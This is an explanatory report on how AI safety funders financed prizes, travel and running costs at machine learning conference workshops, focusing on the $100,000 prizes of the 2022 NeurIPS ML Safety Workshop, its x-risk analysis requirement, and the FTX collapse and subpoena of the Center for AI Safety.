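# Prize money and sponsorship from AI safety funders at machine learning conference workshops

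## How conference workshops are run and paid for

Since about 2020, foundations and nonprofits concerned with AI safety have funded paper prizes, attendees' travel and running costs for workshops at the large machine learning conferences. AI safety is research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. These funders worry above all about existential risk, the chance that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. Most of their workshop funding counts as field-building, which is spending meant to increase the number or quality of people working on a subject rather than to fund particular research.

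Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, unlike biologists and economists, who use journals. Three conferences cover the whole field: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) in December, ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) in July and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) in spring. CVPR, held every year in North America, and ECCV (the European Conference on Computer Vision), held every second year, cover software that interprets images and video. All five have a main program with demanding peer review and set aside a day or two for workshops. A workshop is an event within the conference, usually one day long, with its own organizers, topic and call for papers (the public invitation to submit work).

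### From proposal to poster session

Researchers who want to run a workshop send the conference a short proposal several months ahead, and the conference rejects most of them. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals for this December's workshops in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. ICLR (2026) accepted 40 of 135, as many as its venue in Rio de Janeiro had rooms for. In ICML's 2026 call for proposals, the workshop chairs gave "AI Safety" as an example of a theme too general to set a proposal apart, and suggested something as narrow as how models represent uncertainty when the data change. They also favored first or second editions over long-running series, which makes it harder for a funder to build up an annual event.

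*Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by the workshop chairs Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, lists selection criteria that include the importance of the topic, the room for discussion, the speakers, and the diversity and experience of the organizing team. Money is not a criterion, the chairs do not ask whether a workshop has a sponsor, and nothing in the guidance lets a funder buy a slot. A sponsor might still help a little, since proposals must describe any efforts to include a diverse range of participants, and the chairs mention subsidies as one such effort.

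Once a conference accepts a workshop proposal, the organizers publish a call for papers, and authors have only weeks to respond. In 2026, the suggested paper deadline came five weeks after organizers were notified at ICML and seven weeks after at NeurIPS. The ICLR schedule for 2027 allows nine weeks. A researcher who first hears of a prize in the call can therefore finish a project, add a section to it, or choose which workshop to send it to, but has little time to start a new one.

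Organizers also seek existing work. In *Your NeurIPS Workshop was Accepted*, a guide on the conference's blog for organizers of its 2023 workshops, McAllister and Gal advise setting the submission deadline after the main conference has sent out its decisions, to attract papers it rejected. They suggest a deadline one week after those decisions. Some of the papers competing for a workshop prize are therefore finished before the prize is announced.

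Workshop papers are reviewed lightly. McAllister and Gal treat review as optional, put the usual acceptance rate at 50 to 90 percent, and advise organizers to consider overruling a reviewer who rejects a new idea because its experiments are weak. The NeurIPS chairs now expect more, and for 2026 they asked organizers to recruit enough reviewers to give every paper three reviews. Most accepted papers are presented as posters, and a few as short talks.

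NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival, meaning that they appear in no formal proceedings and can generally be published later at a conference or in a journal. In computer vision, ECCV's 2024 call for proposals, *Workshops*, and CVPR's 2026 *Call for Workshop Proposals* both offer workshops a place in the official proceedings. *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, by Araujo, Dieng and colleagues, encourages every workshop to open a track for "tiny" or short papers, partly to bring in authors from outside the usual conference circuit. A four-page, non-archival paper lets a newcomer try out a subject with little effort and still publish the work elsewhere, which makes workshops an obvious place for a funder who wants to attract newcomers.

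### Who pays for what

The conference supplies a room and some equipment, and leaves most other costs to the organizers. *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues) rules out travel money for organizers and speakers, and notes that some workshops have found it elsewhere. ICML has the same policy. ICML's 2025 list of what workshops receive also barred outside food, so organizers who wanted catering had to buy it from the venue or find a sponsor who would.

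| Conference | What a workshop receives | Written rule on sponsors' money and prizes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Room, sound equipment, poster boards, streaming, five free registrations | No rule on sponsors or prizes; organizers or sponsors pay for extras | Zamzmi and colleagues; Zamzmi and colleagues |
| ICML 2025 | Room, sound equipment, five free registrations | Organizers settle funding directly with sponsors; ICML cannot take sponsors' money and distribute it to attendees | ICML |
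| ICLR 2026 and 2027 | Room; four free registrations (2027) | No rule on sponsors or prizes in the 2026 guidance | Araujo and colleagues; ICLR |
| CVPR 2026 | Facilities, a limited number of free registrations | Organizers must manage sponsorship money and any award money | CVPR |
| ECCV 2024 | Rooms, coffee breaks, audiovisual equipment | No rule on sponsors or prizes; organizers are responsible for all other costs | ECCV |

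Workshops get only a handful of free registrations, which at ICML usually go to the invited speakers, and everyone else pays. NeurIPS charged students $200, academics $445 and people from industry $545 at its Mexico City site in 2025. A one-day workshop pass at ECCV in 2026 cost $250, or $125 for students, but each workshop paper needed a listed author with a full registration. That cost at least $805, with no student discount, and could cover two papers. Flights and hotels are extra.

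Sponsors can pay part of this bill. Toneva (2022) asked the company handling NeurIPS registrations, in a message titled *buying extra workshop registrations*, how her workshop on memory in artificial and biological systems could spend leftover sponsor money on 10 to 15 registrations for participants. At the 2025 student and academic rates for Mexico City, those registrations would cost roughly $2,000 to $6,700. In 2022, the Women in Machine Learning workshop (WiML) paid the workshop registration fee for presenting authors who needed it, as far as its funds allowed. Its counterpart in computer vision, WiCV, offered grants toward flights, hotel and registration at ECCV 2024, but warned applicants that the money would probably not cover everything.

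NeurIPS and ICLR both take applications for financial assistance, and contributors to ICLR workshops can apply. A travel grant from an outside funder may therefore bring someone who could not otherwise have attended, or it may replace aid that the person would have received from the conference or a university.

### Sponsors and conflicts of interest

Conferences have for years kept sponsors' money separate from their own, and in 2019 NeurIPS was already telling organizers to handle any outside funding independently of the conference. McAllister and Gal warn that this can be difficult because organizers generally cannot keep the funds in a personal bank account, and a university may charge a fee for holding them or refuse to. They suggest that it may be easiest for the sponsor to pay the recipients directly. Because the sponsor promises the prize and the conference does not hold the money,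 an author whose sponsor fails to pay cannot expect the conference to make up the difference.

The rules on conflicts of interest are much more detailed, but they concern organizers. Under the 2026 NeurIPS guidance, organizers may not give talks at their own workshop. Neither they nor anyone with a close personal tie to them, such as a doctoral student or postdoc, may submit papers to it. Organizers should also stay out of the assessment of any submission from their own institution. Araujo and colleagues imposed the same limits on talks and assessment at ICLR, but not the ban on submitting. Neither document covers sponsors who write the criteria for a prize or help pick the winners. The NeurIPS chairs issue new guidance for each conference, so the 2026 rules may not have applied to organizers in 2022.

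FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, reviewed its sponsorship policy in 2023. The review covered conflicts of interest, openness about who the sponsors are, and ways to limit their influence (FAccT, 2023).

### The size of an ordinary prize

A best-paper award goes to a paper that has already been submitted and reviewed. A grant is awarded before the work is done. In a prize competition, the organizers set a task and publish the scoring method in advance.

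Some best-paper awards carry no money. SafeAI, an academic workshop on AI safety, gave the winners of its 2022 *Best Paper Award* a certificate. The program committee nominated the papers with the best scores, and the workshop chairs voted during the event. Other organizers announce prizes before they have the money for them. *Combining Theory and Benchmarks*, a workshop at ICML 2026, planned several best-paper awards "with associated prizes pending sponsorship".

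When a workshop award includes a prize, it is usually cash, cloud credits (prepaid computing time) or hardware, according to McAllister and Gal. They are skeptical of such prizes. They think a prize worth no more than the trip to the conference may not motivate researchers any further, since they want to submit papers anyway, and they note that the winners often come from laboratories that are already well funded. They would rather see the money go to students who cannot afford to attend. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they come from two people in the field who know how workshops run and who did not have safety funders in mind.

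Judging by their remark, an ordinary cash prize is probably worth about as much as a trip to the conference, or less. Registration costs $200 to $1,045, and with flights and a hotel the trip might cost between several hundred dollars and about $3,000. Firmer figures are hard to find, partly because neither NeurIPS nor ICLR asks organizers to list prizes in their proposals.

A workshop on dialogue systems at COLING 2022, a computational linguistics conference, offered sponsors "silver" status for $5,000 to $10,000 and "platinum" status for $15,000 to $20,000, according to its *Sponsors* page. Platinum sponsors would get an acknowledgement in the opening talk, half a page of advertising and five registrations. These were asking prices, and sponsors may have paid less or not come forward. The highest price was a fifth of the $100,000 in paper prizes that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety,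 who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Dan H, announced for the ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS the same year.

### The safety funders and what they buy

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and field-building, was responsible for the 2022 workshop's prizes. CAIS also lists among its past projects a competition at the same conference on detecting hidden functions in neural networks, and three best-paper awards at ECCV 2022 for work on making models robust to unforeseen attacks. The FTX Future Fund, which existed from February to November 2022, was the grant-making fund of the foundation attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

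Prizes, travel grants and money for running costs reach people at different times, so they can influence different decisions. A prize is awarded after the work is finished, so it can affect that work only if the author knew about it in time and thought the chance of winning was worth some effort. A prize that people expect to be offered again the next year can influence work over a longer period. A travel grant affects who attends, and perhaps whom they meet. Money for running costs pays for things like speakers' flights, catering and extra equipment. It may determine how good an event is, or whether anyone agrees to organize it, without influencing any author's choice of subject.

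A payment can do one of three things for a researcher. It can change what they work on, so that someone who would have spent the autumn making image classifiers faster looks for hidden flaws in them instead. It can lead someone already working on the subject to do more, such as running more experiments or writing a second paper. Or it can reward work the researcher would have done anyway. Economists and funders call the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the money the payment's counterfactual effect. If the work would have been the same, the payment has no effect on research, however good the winning paper is.

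A list of winners isn't enough to tell whether the prizes changed what people worked on. A newcomer on the list may have been moving into safety already, and an established safety researcher may have written an extra paper because of the prize. An evaluation has to establish how many people took up AI safety, or did more of it, because of the money spent at these workshops, and how much of that money went to people who would have done the same work without it.

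## The 2022 NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop: prize rules, payments and the collapse of its sponsor

Dan Hendrycks, writing as Dan H, announced the ML Safety Workshop and its $100,000 in prizes in July 2022. As far as he and his colleagues knew, no workshop at a leading machine learning conference had discussed existential risk so openly. Documents from the time show most of the prize rules, but the payments are harder to trace, and it is still unclear whose money went to the winners.

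### The call for papers

Hendrycks invited papers in four areas. Robustness covers building systems that withstand adversaries, such as someone who slightly alters a photograph so that a classifier misreads it. Monitoring covers detecting bad behavior and finding unexpected functions in a model. It includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and research on Trojans, which are hidden behaviors that appear only under certain conditions. Alignment covers building models that represent human values and act on them safely, although those values are hard to write down. Systemic safety applies machine learning to reduce wider risks in how people handle AI, for example by defending computer networks.

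Much of this was ordinary machine learning. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) included a table of twelve research problems from these areas. They gave adversarial robustness their lowest rating for neglect because many people already worked on it, and rated all four alignment problems as highly neglected. The announcement did not set aside a larger share of the prizes for the alignment problems, so papers on widely studied subjects could compete on equal terms.

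Researchers with such papers could also have submitted them to other workshops. NeurIPS's spreadsheet of its 2022 workshops included events on trustworthy and socially responsible machine learning, robust models of sequences, data that change between training and use, and monitoring systems after release. A finished robustness paper would have suited several of them. A large prize could therefore draw papers away from other workshops without changing anyone's research, so even a very high number of submissions would not have been good evidence of new interest in safety.

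The deadline was September 30, according to the ML Safety Newsletter, a CAIS publication. Authors who saw the July announcement had between two and three months, enough time to extend a project or perhaps finish a small new one. Conferences now suggest five to nine weeks. NeurIPS required every workshop to tell authors its decisions by October 20, so reviewers had less than three weeks.

The workshop took place online on December 9, as did at least 14 others. NeurIPS had held its in-person workshops the week before, and it allowed the online ones up to seven hours. Sharon Li, Bo Li and Dorsa Sadigh, all university researchers, spoke on a panel. The recording, NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2022), is dated December 2, but the spreadsheet lists the workshop on December 9. Since nobody had to travel, the workshop needed no travel grants, and nearly all the money could go to prizes. However, any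 newcomer who won one did not meet the other participants in person.

Hendrycks did not name a sponsor or an organizing committee in the announcement, and NeurIPS listed only a shared email address as the contact. CAIS counts the workshop as one of its projects.

### Two pots of $50,000

Half of the money was for best papers and half for x-risk analyses, in which authors explained how their work related to existential risk. Hendrycks did not announce how many prizes there would be, who would judge them, or whether one paper could win both kinds of prize.

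Best-paper awards rank papers against each other, but the analysis money was for researchers who explained the connection "adequately", which reads more like a pass mark. If the judges had split $50,000 equally among the papers that passed, ten papers would have received $5,000 each, and fifty would have received $1,000 each. Authors could not know in September how large their share would be, though even $1,000 is decent pay for a few days of writing.

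The same issue of the newsletter advertised competitions with prizes of $625,000 for models that forecast world events, $250,000 for finding tasks at which language models get worse as they grow, $100,000 for models that recognize when a moral question is unclear, and $50,000 for detecting Trojans. The workshop's best-paper award was probably among the least likely of all these prizes to redirect anyone's research, because it could go to work already under way, whereas the competitions were for set tasks.

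### What an analysis had to contain

The announcement required authors competing for the analysis prizes to explain how their work related to existential risk from AI, and to engage with existing arguments about that risk or existing strategies for reducing it. The newsletter's editors worded the requirement more loosely, asking for a discussion of how the paper related to reducing "catastrophic or existential risks". This left room for authors who worried about serious accidents but doubted that AI could end humanity.

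Neither version required authors to believe that the risk was high. An analysis that found an argument for existential risk weak would seem to meet the announcement's conditions. It would fit less well with the newsletter's emphasis on reducing risk, so a cautious author would probably have avoided writing one.

For background, Hendrycks referred authors to two earlier pieces he had helped write, the paper *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and the forum post *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*. He did not prescribe a format, but he and Mazeika had designed a questionnaire that year called the x-risk sheet and published it with a template that researchers could paste into their papers. The sheet is the best guide to what the organizers had in mind, although authors may have been free to write something else.

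Hendrycks and Mazeika begin with a formula from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. A chemical plant can reduce the risk of a leak by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building far from houses (exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability). Hendrycks and Mazeika think that in AI, robustness research reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, alignment makes the model itself less hazardous, and systemic safety can reduce all three. They also divide the product by people's ability to cope with an accident. For an existential catastrophe that ability is zero by definition, so the risk has no upper limit.

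Their running example is anomaly detection, or spotting inputs or behavior unlike anything seen before. A researcher working on it could argue that a good detector would warn operators when a model starts to exploit a badly specified goal, or when someone uses it to develop weapons. Hendrycks and Mazeika think it simplistic to require that a paper directly avert a disaster, and they accept indirect contributions such as better standards, cheaper safety features or a stronger safety culture among developers. Including these makes the analysis more realistic, since accidents in complex systems rarely have a single cause. It also makes the analysis easier to write, because researchers can claim at least one such contribution for almost any competent paper on reliability.

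They also expect an argument that the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. A more capable model often scores better on safety tests, but it can also do more damage, so the overall effect of a method that raises both safety scores and capabilities is uncertain. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore recommend measuring both, for instance by checking whether a better anomaly detector also makes an image classifier more accurate on ordinary pictures. If accuracy doesn't change, the author has a clearer case.

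The sheet has fifteen questions. Seven require written answers, including a scenario in which the research could prevent sudden, large-scale loss of life and a way it might bring existential risks closer. The other eight are checkboxes, and each tick marks a possible weakness.

| Box | When the author ticks it | Why Hendrycks and Mazeika ask |
|---|---|---|
| Result fragility | The findings need strong theoretical assumptions, lack tests on leading models or tasks, or depend on exact settings | Fragile results are less likely to influence how developers build AI |
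| Problem difficulty | No practical system is likely to do the task much better than people | A future AI at human level could make the work obsolete |
| Human unreliability | The method relies on features designed by hand, on experts or on people being dependable | People make mistakes, and methods built by hand tend to lose out |
| Competitive pressures | The method costs a lot in capability or economic value | Companies may drop it unless regulation forces them to use it |
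| General tasks | The work advances tasks that capabilities researchers already pursue | It may speed up AI in general |
| General goals | The work helps with a broad ability such as reasoning, planning or efficiency | It may speed up AI in general |
| Correlation with general aptitude | In people, intelligence or education strongly predicts the ability | The ability may be little more than intelligence under another name |
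| Safety via capabilities | Safety improves alongside, or because of, other capabilities | The side effects on capabilities may be large |

Ticking a box did not disqualify a paper. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five published papers, including two of their own, and ticked boxes themselves. For a well-known method of training image classifiers on deliberately altered pictures, they ticked the box on competitive pressures because the method makes classifiers less accurate on normal pictures and costs more to run.

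Some of their answers are candid. For a set of text games that test whether AI agents behave morally, they admit that they sped up widely used software to run their experiments, which helped capabilities research a little. For a method of finding Trojans, they grant that the work could be irrelevant if the Trojans researchers plant in today's models look nothing like hidden functions in advanced AI. Other answers give little information. For a theoretical paper on why AI agents might seek power, they answer the question about possible harm with "N/A".

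The last four boxes in the table reflect the contested opinion that safety research should avoid advancing capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge the objection that some safety problems can only be studied in more capable systems, but reply that there are enough other neglected problems to work on. A researcher who disagreed could still enter, but had reason to wonder how the judges would view the entry. Hendrycks had helped write the sheet, announced the prize, and belonged to the organization behind it. Prize givers normally set the criteria, but criteria based on the sheet would have included an opinion on which research is worth doing.

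### Paying for an appendix

CAIS later wrote that it had given awards to researchers who put an x-risk analysis in the appendix of their paper, which is an unusual thing to pay for. In September, an author can do little to strengthen results that are already in, even with $50,000 offered for best papers. The same author can write an appendix in perhaps a few days, on almost any subject within the workshop's four areas. The analysis prize was therefore more likely than the best-paper prize to change what researchers did, but the change was much smaller.

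Hendrycks gave no reason in the announcement for paying for analyses. In their paper, he and Mazeika give a reason for writing them, which is that AI safety research often aims to reduce existential risk without any careful account of how. They hoped the sheet would help researchers think this through and help others evaluate their work. They also consider it progress in itself when a field comes to treat safety concerns as normal. CAIS has since given a reason closer to field-building, saying that the prizes may have led some authors to shift their later research slightly toward safety.

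This is plausible for some authors. To write a decent analysis, a computer vision researcher who had never thought about existential risk would have to read a few of the arguments and connect one to their own work, and people do sometimes change their minds that way. The appendix would also introduce the subject to reviewers and readers who had come for the technical content.

However, an author who is paid to explain how a paper reduces existential risk has a motive to find a connection, even an unconvincing one, and a judge cannot easily tell a sincere analysis from a competent one. A published analysis is therefore weak evidence that its author took the risk seriously, let alone that they went on to work on it. People who already knew the literature could write the appendix with less effort and were more likely to win. This half of the prize money had more chance of reaching someone new,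 but it may have gone largely to existing safety researchers.

A stronger test would have been to ask the winners a year or two later what they were working on, and to compare them with authors who had submitted similar papers without an analysis.

### Papers and awards

Neither Hendrycks nor the newsletter's editors could give the number of submissions in advance, and CAIS's list of past projects omits it, along with the numbers of accepted papers and awards. *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety* (2022), an issue of a weekly newsletter published on the day of the workshop, briefly summarized fifteen papers that its writers found especially interesting. At least one paper outside those fifteen won an award, so the workshop accepted at least sixteen.

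The fifteen papers give some idea of what people submitted. Six are about attacks on models, ways around their safeguards, or robustness in general, including one on how easily users could bypass the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Two are about inputs unlike a model's training data. Others are closer to concerns about advanced AI. For example, Skalse and Abate showed that some instructions, such as always being able to return to the starting point, cannot be expressed as maximizing a reward. One paper proposed a better formula for predicting how a model's performance changes with its size and training, which is useful to people whether or not they work on safety and is not obviously safety research.

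The writers chose these papers because they liked them, so the proportions may not hold for the whole workshop. One would expect a mixture like this if most authors had sent in work they were doing anyway. It would also be consistent with the prizes having persuaded some of them to try safety research, since a robustness researcher's first safety paper would most likely be about robustness.

The organizers gave at least one best-paper award, to four members of the University of Oxford's computer science department, according to the university's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*. Their paper proposes ways to measure how much an agent that learns by trial and error has disturbed its surroundings, so that training can discourage side effects and still let the agent finish its task. The university did not mention a sum of money.

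CAIS later estimated that awards made up $100,000 of the workshop's $110,000 budget. This matches the announcement and, together with the Oxford award and CAIS's statement about the appendices, makes it likely that the organizers paid most or all of what they had promised. However, it is a planning figure and does not show what each winner received. Without the number of submissions and the individual sums, nobody can calculate entrants' chances of winning or tell whether a typical award was large enough to matter to a salaried researcher.

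### FTX and the subpoena

The FTX Future Fund reputedly sponsored the workshop. The fund does not appear in Hendrycks's announcement, and the editors of the ML Safety Newsletter mentioned it only as the host of a separate contest, with prizes from $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that tested the fund's assumptions about the future of AI. It is therefore unclear whether the fund contributed directly to the paper prizes, or how much it gave if it did.

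FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and the Future Fund's team resigned the same month. The deadline for papers had passed in September, and authors should have had their decisions by October 20, so the collapse came too late to discourage anyone from entering. It could still have affected whether the winners were paid and whether the workshop returned the following year. CAIS lists no later edition, so researchers could not plan their work around a recurring prize. FTX's failure may not be why there was no later edition, since NeurIPS rejects most workshop proposals.

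FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023), which covers a motion that FTX's new management filed in the Delaware bankruptcy court on October 25, 2023. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) dates the payments to between May and September 2022. CAIS was announcing the workshop and collecting papers for it during those months. A sum of $100,000 would have been about 1.5 percent of the total.

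CAIS had this money before the collapse but could not be sure of keeping it. In the United States, a bankrupt company's managers can sometimes recover gifts it made while insolvent, so that creditors can share them. A charity may have to repay such a gift even if it has already spent the money in good faith. FTX's new management was trying to recover millions of dollars that Sam Bankman-Fried, the company's founder, had given to politicians, nonprofits and celebrities.

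FTX's motion sought a subpoena, a legal order that would require CAIS to produce records of the payments and related documents. PYMNTS reported from the filing that CAIS had refused to provide an accounting voluntarily. A phone call on August 22, 2023 and emails in early October did not settle the matter, and CAIS did not reply to a formal request on October 10. This is FTX's account, and CAIS had not answered PYMNTS's request for comment when the article was published.

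Both articles appeared around the time of the filing and cover only the request, not what the court decided or whether CAIS returned any of the money. PYMNTS describes the $6.5 million as a gift from Bankman-Fried and mentions neither the Future Fund nor the workshop, so its account is not evidence that FTX's money reached the prizewinners, though it may have. CAIS was receiving large sums from FTX when it promised the prizes, which probably made them easier to promise.

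### Open Philanthropy's grants

Other funders responded quickly to the collapse. By the day of the workshop, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk, had doubled its budget for one type of grant to help replace the missing FTX money, according to *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety*. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended a $5,160,000 grant to CAIS in November 2022, the month FTX failed. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) lists the purpose as general support, so CAIS could decide how to spend the money.

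A second grant, of $1,433,000, is more closely connected with NeurIPS. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's giving, dates it to February 2023, two months after the workshop, in *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023). The grant mainly funded a fellowship that brought philosophers to work on conceptual problems in AI safety. The fellows wrote eighteen papers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, and received $50,000 to run their own workshop.

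The same grant also supported a workshop on adversarial robustness and prizes for "safety-related competitions" at NeurIPS 2022. Those prizes may be the ML Safety Workshop's $100,000. The grant's title includes "NeurIPS Prizes", and the plural "competitions" is also some evidence, since CAIS lists two projects at NeurIPS 2022, the workshop and the Trojan detection competition.

The money was more likely for the Trojan competition, which had a set task and $50,000 in prizes, because people do not usually call best-paper awards a competition. Open Philanthropy also mentioned the robustness workshop in its description of the grant, and it would probably have mentioned the ML Safety Workshop too if the grant had paid for both. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures breaks down the $1,433,000, so the description does not confirm this.

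The late date suggests that some of the money covered prizes that CAIS had already promised, or even paid. If FTX had planned to fund those prizes, Open Philanthropy may have been replacing that money. Open Philanthropy's two grants total $6,593,000, close to the minimum that FTX says it gave CAIS, but Open Philanthropy did not describe either grant as a replacement, and the similarity may be a coincidence. CAIS could also have paid the winners from the general support grant, in which case the payments would not appear in a funder's records.

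## What grant records show: prizes, travel and running costs from 2020 to 2026

Safety funders rarely spent close to $100,000 on a conference workshop. Published records give the amounts of six other payments to workshops at the large machine learning conferences. Four were below $7,000, and the largest was $30,000. The records are incomplete, but they show roughly what a more typical payment bought.

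### Support before 2020

Safety funders were already sponsoring workshops in 2016. That year Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford University, helped organize two called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. Steinhardt (2016), in *CfP*, named no sponsor when he invited papers for the first, held at ICML in New York, but two of its organizers worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. In his call for papers for the second, held that December at NIPS (now NeurIPS), he thanked Open Philanthropy and two research centers in Cambridge, England: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. He did not state any amounts.

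CSER sponsored the second workshop for reasons similar to those CAIS gave later. It wrote that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers somewhere to publish. CSER counted 29 papers and credited the event with encouraging leading AI researchers to publish on safety, but it did not compare this with what they would have published anyway. The call for papers covered subjects such as unfamiliar or hostile inputs and monitoring large systems, so many contributors could have submitted existing work.

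Open Philanthropy also gave Stanford $6,771 for a NIPS workshop on machine learning and computer security, probably the one held in 2017. In 2019, Viktoriya Krakovna helped organize the Safe ML workshop at ICLR, partly to bring together people working on present-day safety problems and people worried about more advanced systems. About 100 people came. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, counted 35 accepted papers, including five on long-term safety and 14 on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model.

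Those 14 papers were 40 percent of the total. Papers on attacks and robustness were also 40 percent of the 15 that newsletter writers picked out from the 2022 ML Safety Workshop. The 15 were not a representative sample and the two calls for papers differed, but there is no sign in this comparison that $100,000 changed the kind of work people submitted.

Krakovna's report appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. She thanked the workshop's sponsors without naming them, so her report doesn't show whether the institute was one of them.

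### Payments since 2020

Anyone who wants a list of sponsored workshops has to assemble it from funders' records and workshop websites. Open Philanthropy described most of its workshop grants in a sentence or two. Good Ventures' *International Conference on Learning Representations* and *International Conference on Machine Learning* (2025) give dates for some of them. The Future Fund gave examples of its grants up to mid-June 2022 in a public progress update (FTX Future Fund, 2022). The organizers of two workshops also thanked their sponsors online (ICLR, 2021; ICML's *Trustworthy AI for Good*, 2026).

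| Event | Funder | Recipient | Sum | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning, ICLR 2020 | Open Philanthropy (May 2020) | ICLR | $3,500 | Best-paper awards | Open Philanthropy; Good Ventures |
| Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning, ICML 2020 | Open Philanthropy | Smitha Milli | $370 | Support for an online workshop | Open Philanthropy |
| Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems, ICLR 2021 | Open Philanthropy | ICLR | $3,000 | Two paper awards and free registrations | Good Ventures; ICLR |
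| Workshop at ECCV 2022 | FTX Future Fund (by June 2022) | Not named | $30,000 | Three paper prizes | FTX Future Fund |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, NeurIPS 2022 | FTX Future Fund (by June 2022) | Not named | $50,000 | Competition prizes | FTX Future Fund |
| Competition for LLM and Agent Safety, NeurIPS 2024 | Open Philanthropy | Virtue AI | $30,000 | Competition prizes | Open Philanthropy |
| Technical AI governance workshop, ICML 2025 | Open Philanthropy (June 2025) | ICML | $12,545 | Support for the workshop | Good Ventures |
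| Trustworthy AI for Good, ICML 2026 | Cooperative AI Foundation | Authors | Not published | One paper prize and travel | ICML |

The 2020 prize money probably had no effect on the papers it rewarded. Authors had to submit by February 12 and the workshop took place on April 26, but Good Ventures dates the grant to May. Open Philanthropy may have agreed to the grant earlier, since the organizers thanked it for a grant that "will fund a best paper award". However, the organizers did not mention an award in the call for papers on ICLR's *Towards Trustworthy ML* (2020), so authors may not have known about it.

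The organizers did try to change what people worked on, but through the call for papers, which costs a funder nothing. Most robustness research at the time assumed an attacker who could change an image only very slightly, by some mathematical measure of distance. The organizers called this a "toy" problem and asked for work on real systems that someone might attack, such as malware detectors and voice assistants. A researcher who read the call in time could at least have chosen a different example to test.

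In 2021 Open Philanthropy funded a $1,000 best-paper award and a $500 runner-up award, both within the usual range for workshop prizes. The rest of the money paid for free registrations, which the organizers called travel grants even though the conference was online.

### How unusual $100,000 was

Open Philanthropy's four workshop grants in the table add up to $19,415. The earlier grant to Stanford brings the total to $26,186, about a quarter of what Hendrycks offered for a single online workshop. The ECCV prizes, the next largest sum for workshop papers, came to less than a third of Hendrycks's offer.

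The same amount would have been ordinary for a competition. The Trojan Detection Challenge offered $50,000, the 2024 competition on language models and agents offered at least $30,000, and other contests advertised alongside the ML Safety Workshop offered far more. Open Philanthropy paid $20,000 to winning teams in the safety category of a hackathon hosted by a center at Berkeley, including $5,000 to each of the two people who made the first-place entry.

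Large prizes were also popular with safety funders in 2022. The FTX Future Fund had put $900,000 into a prize for blogs and $100,000 into a contest for criticism of effective altruism, the movement that supplies much of the money for AI safety. It listed "tests of prizes" among its priorities for the rest of the year. The ML Safety Workshop fits this pattern better than that of past best-paper awards, since it offered contest-sized prizes for papers that researchers might already have written.

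Prize money of $100,000 was exceptional for a workshop, and lessons from it may not apply to the usual $1,000. A $1,000 prize is unlikely to persuade anyone to change fields. If it does any good, it is probably by adding a line to a young researcher's CV, which a certificate could do for less money.

### The ECCV prizes

The $30,000 for ECCV was a regrant, meaning that someone outside the Future Fund chose the grant using a budget the fund had given them. More than 100 people had such budgets in 2022, ranging from $100,000 to a few million dollars. The fund's staff reviewed their choices, mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved a grant within 72 hours. The fund paid these people according to how much they gave away and how well. By mid-June they had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million.

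The system suited small, quick payments such as workshop prizes, which a large foundation might not find worth the staff time. It also makes the payments harder to trace. The fund did not publish who chose the ECCV grant or who received the money, though CAIS lists the awards among its past projects.

Split equally, the $30,000 would have given each of three papers $10,000, ten times the best-paper award at ICLR the year before. The papers were meant to be about adversarial robustness, but with "higher relevance to long-term threat models" than usual. A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do. In computer vision, researchers usually assume that the attacker makes tiny changes of a known kind to an image. CAIS says the awards were for robustness to unforeseen attacks, where defenders don't know in advance what kind of change to expect. This matters more to people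 worried about a future system that can invent its own attacks.

This was a sensible way to use a prize. Adversarial robustness was already crowded, so there was little point in paying more people to enter the subject, but a prize for a neglected part of it might persuade researchers already in the subject to shift their work slightly. An author with a working defense, for example, could test it against a few unfamiliar attacks without starting a new project. The prize could only have this effect if authors knew the criterion before submitting, and it is unclear from the fund's description whether the call for papers included it. If the judges applied it only afterwards, they were rewarding authors who already agreed with them.

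The fund also made more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to spend a summer on research or study, mostly in AI safety. The $30,000 for ECCV would have covered between one and ten of these grants, depending on their size. Students who take the grants agree to spend the summer on the subject, a commitment that prizewinners don't make.

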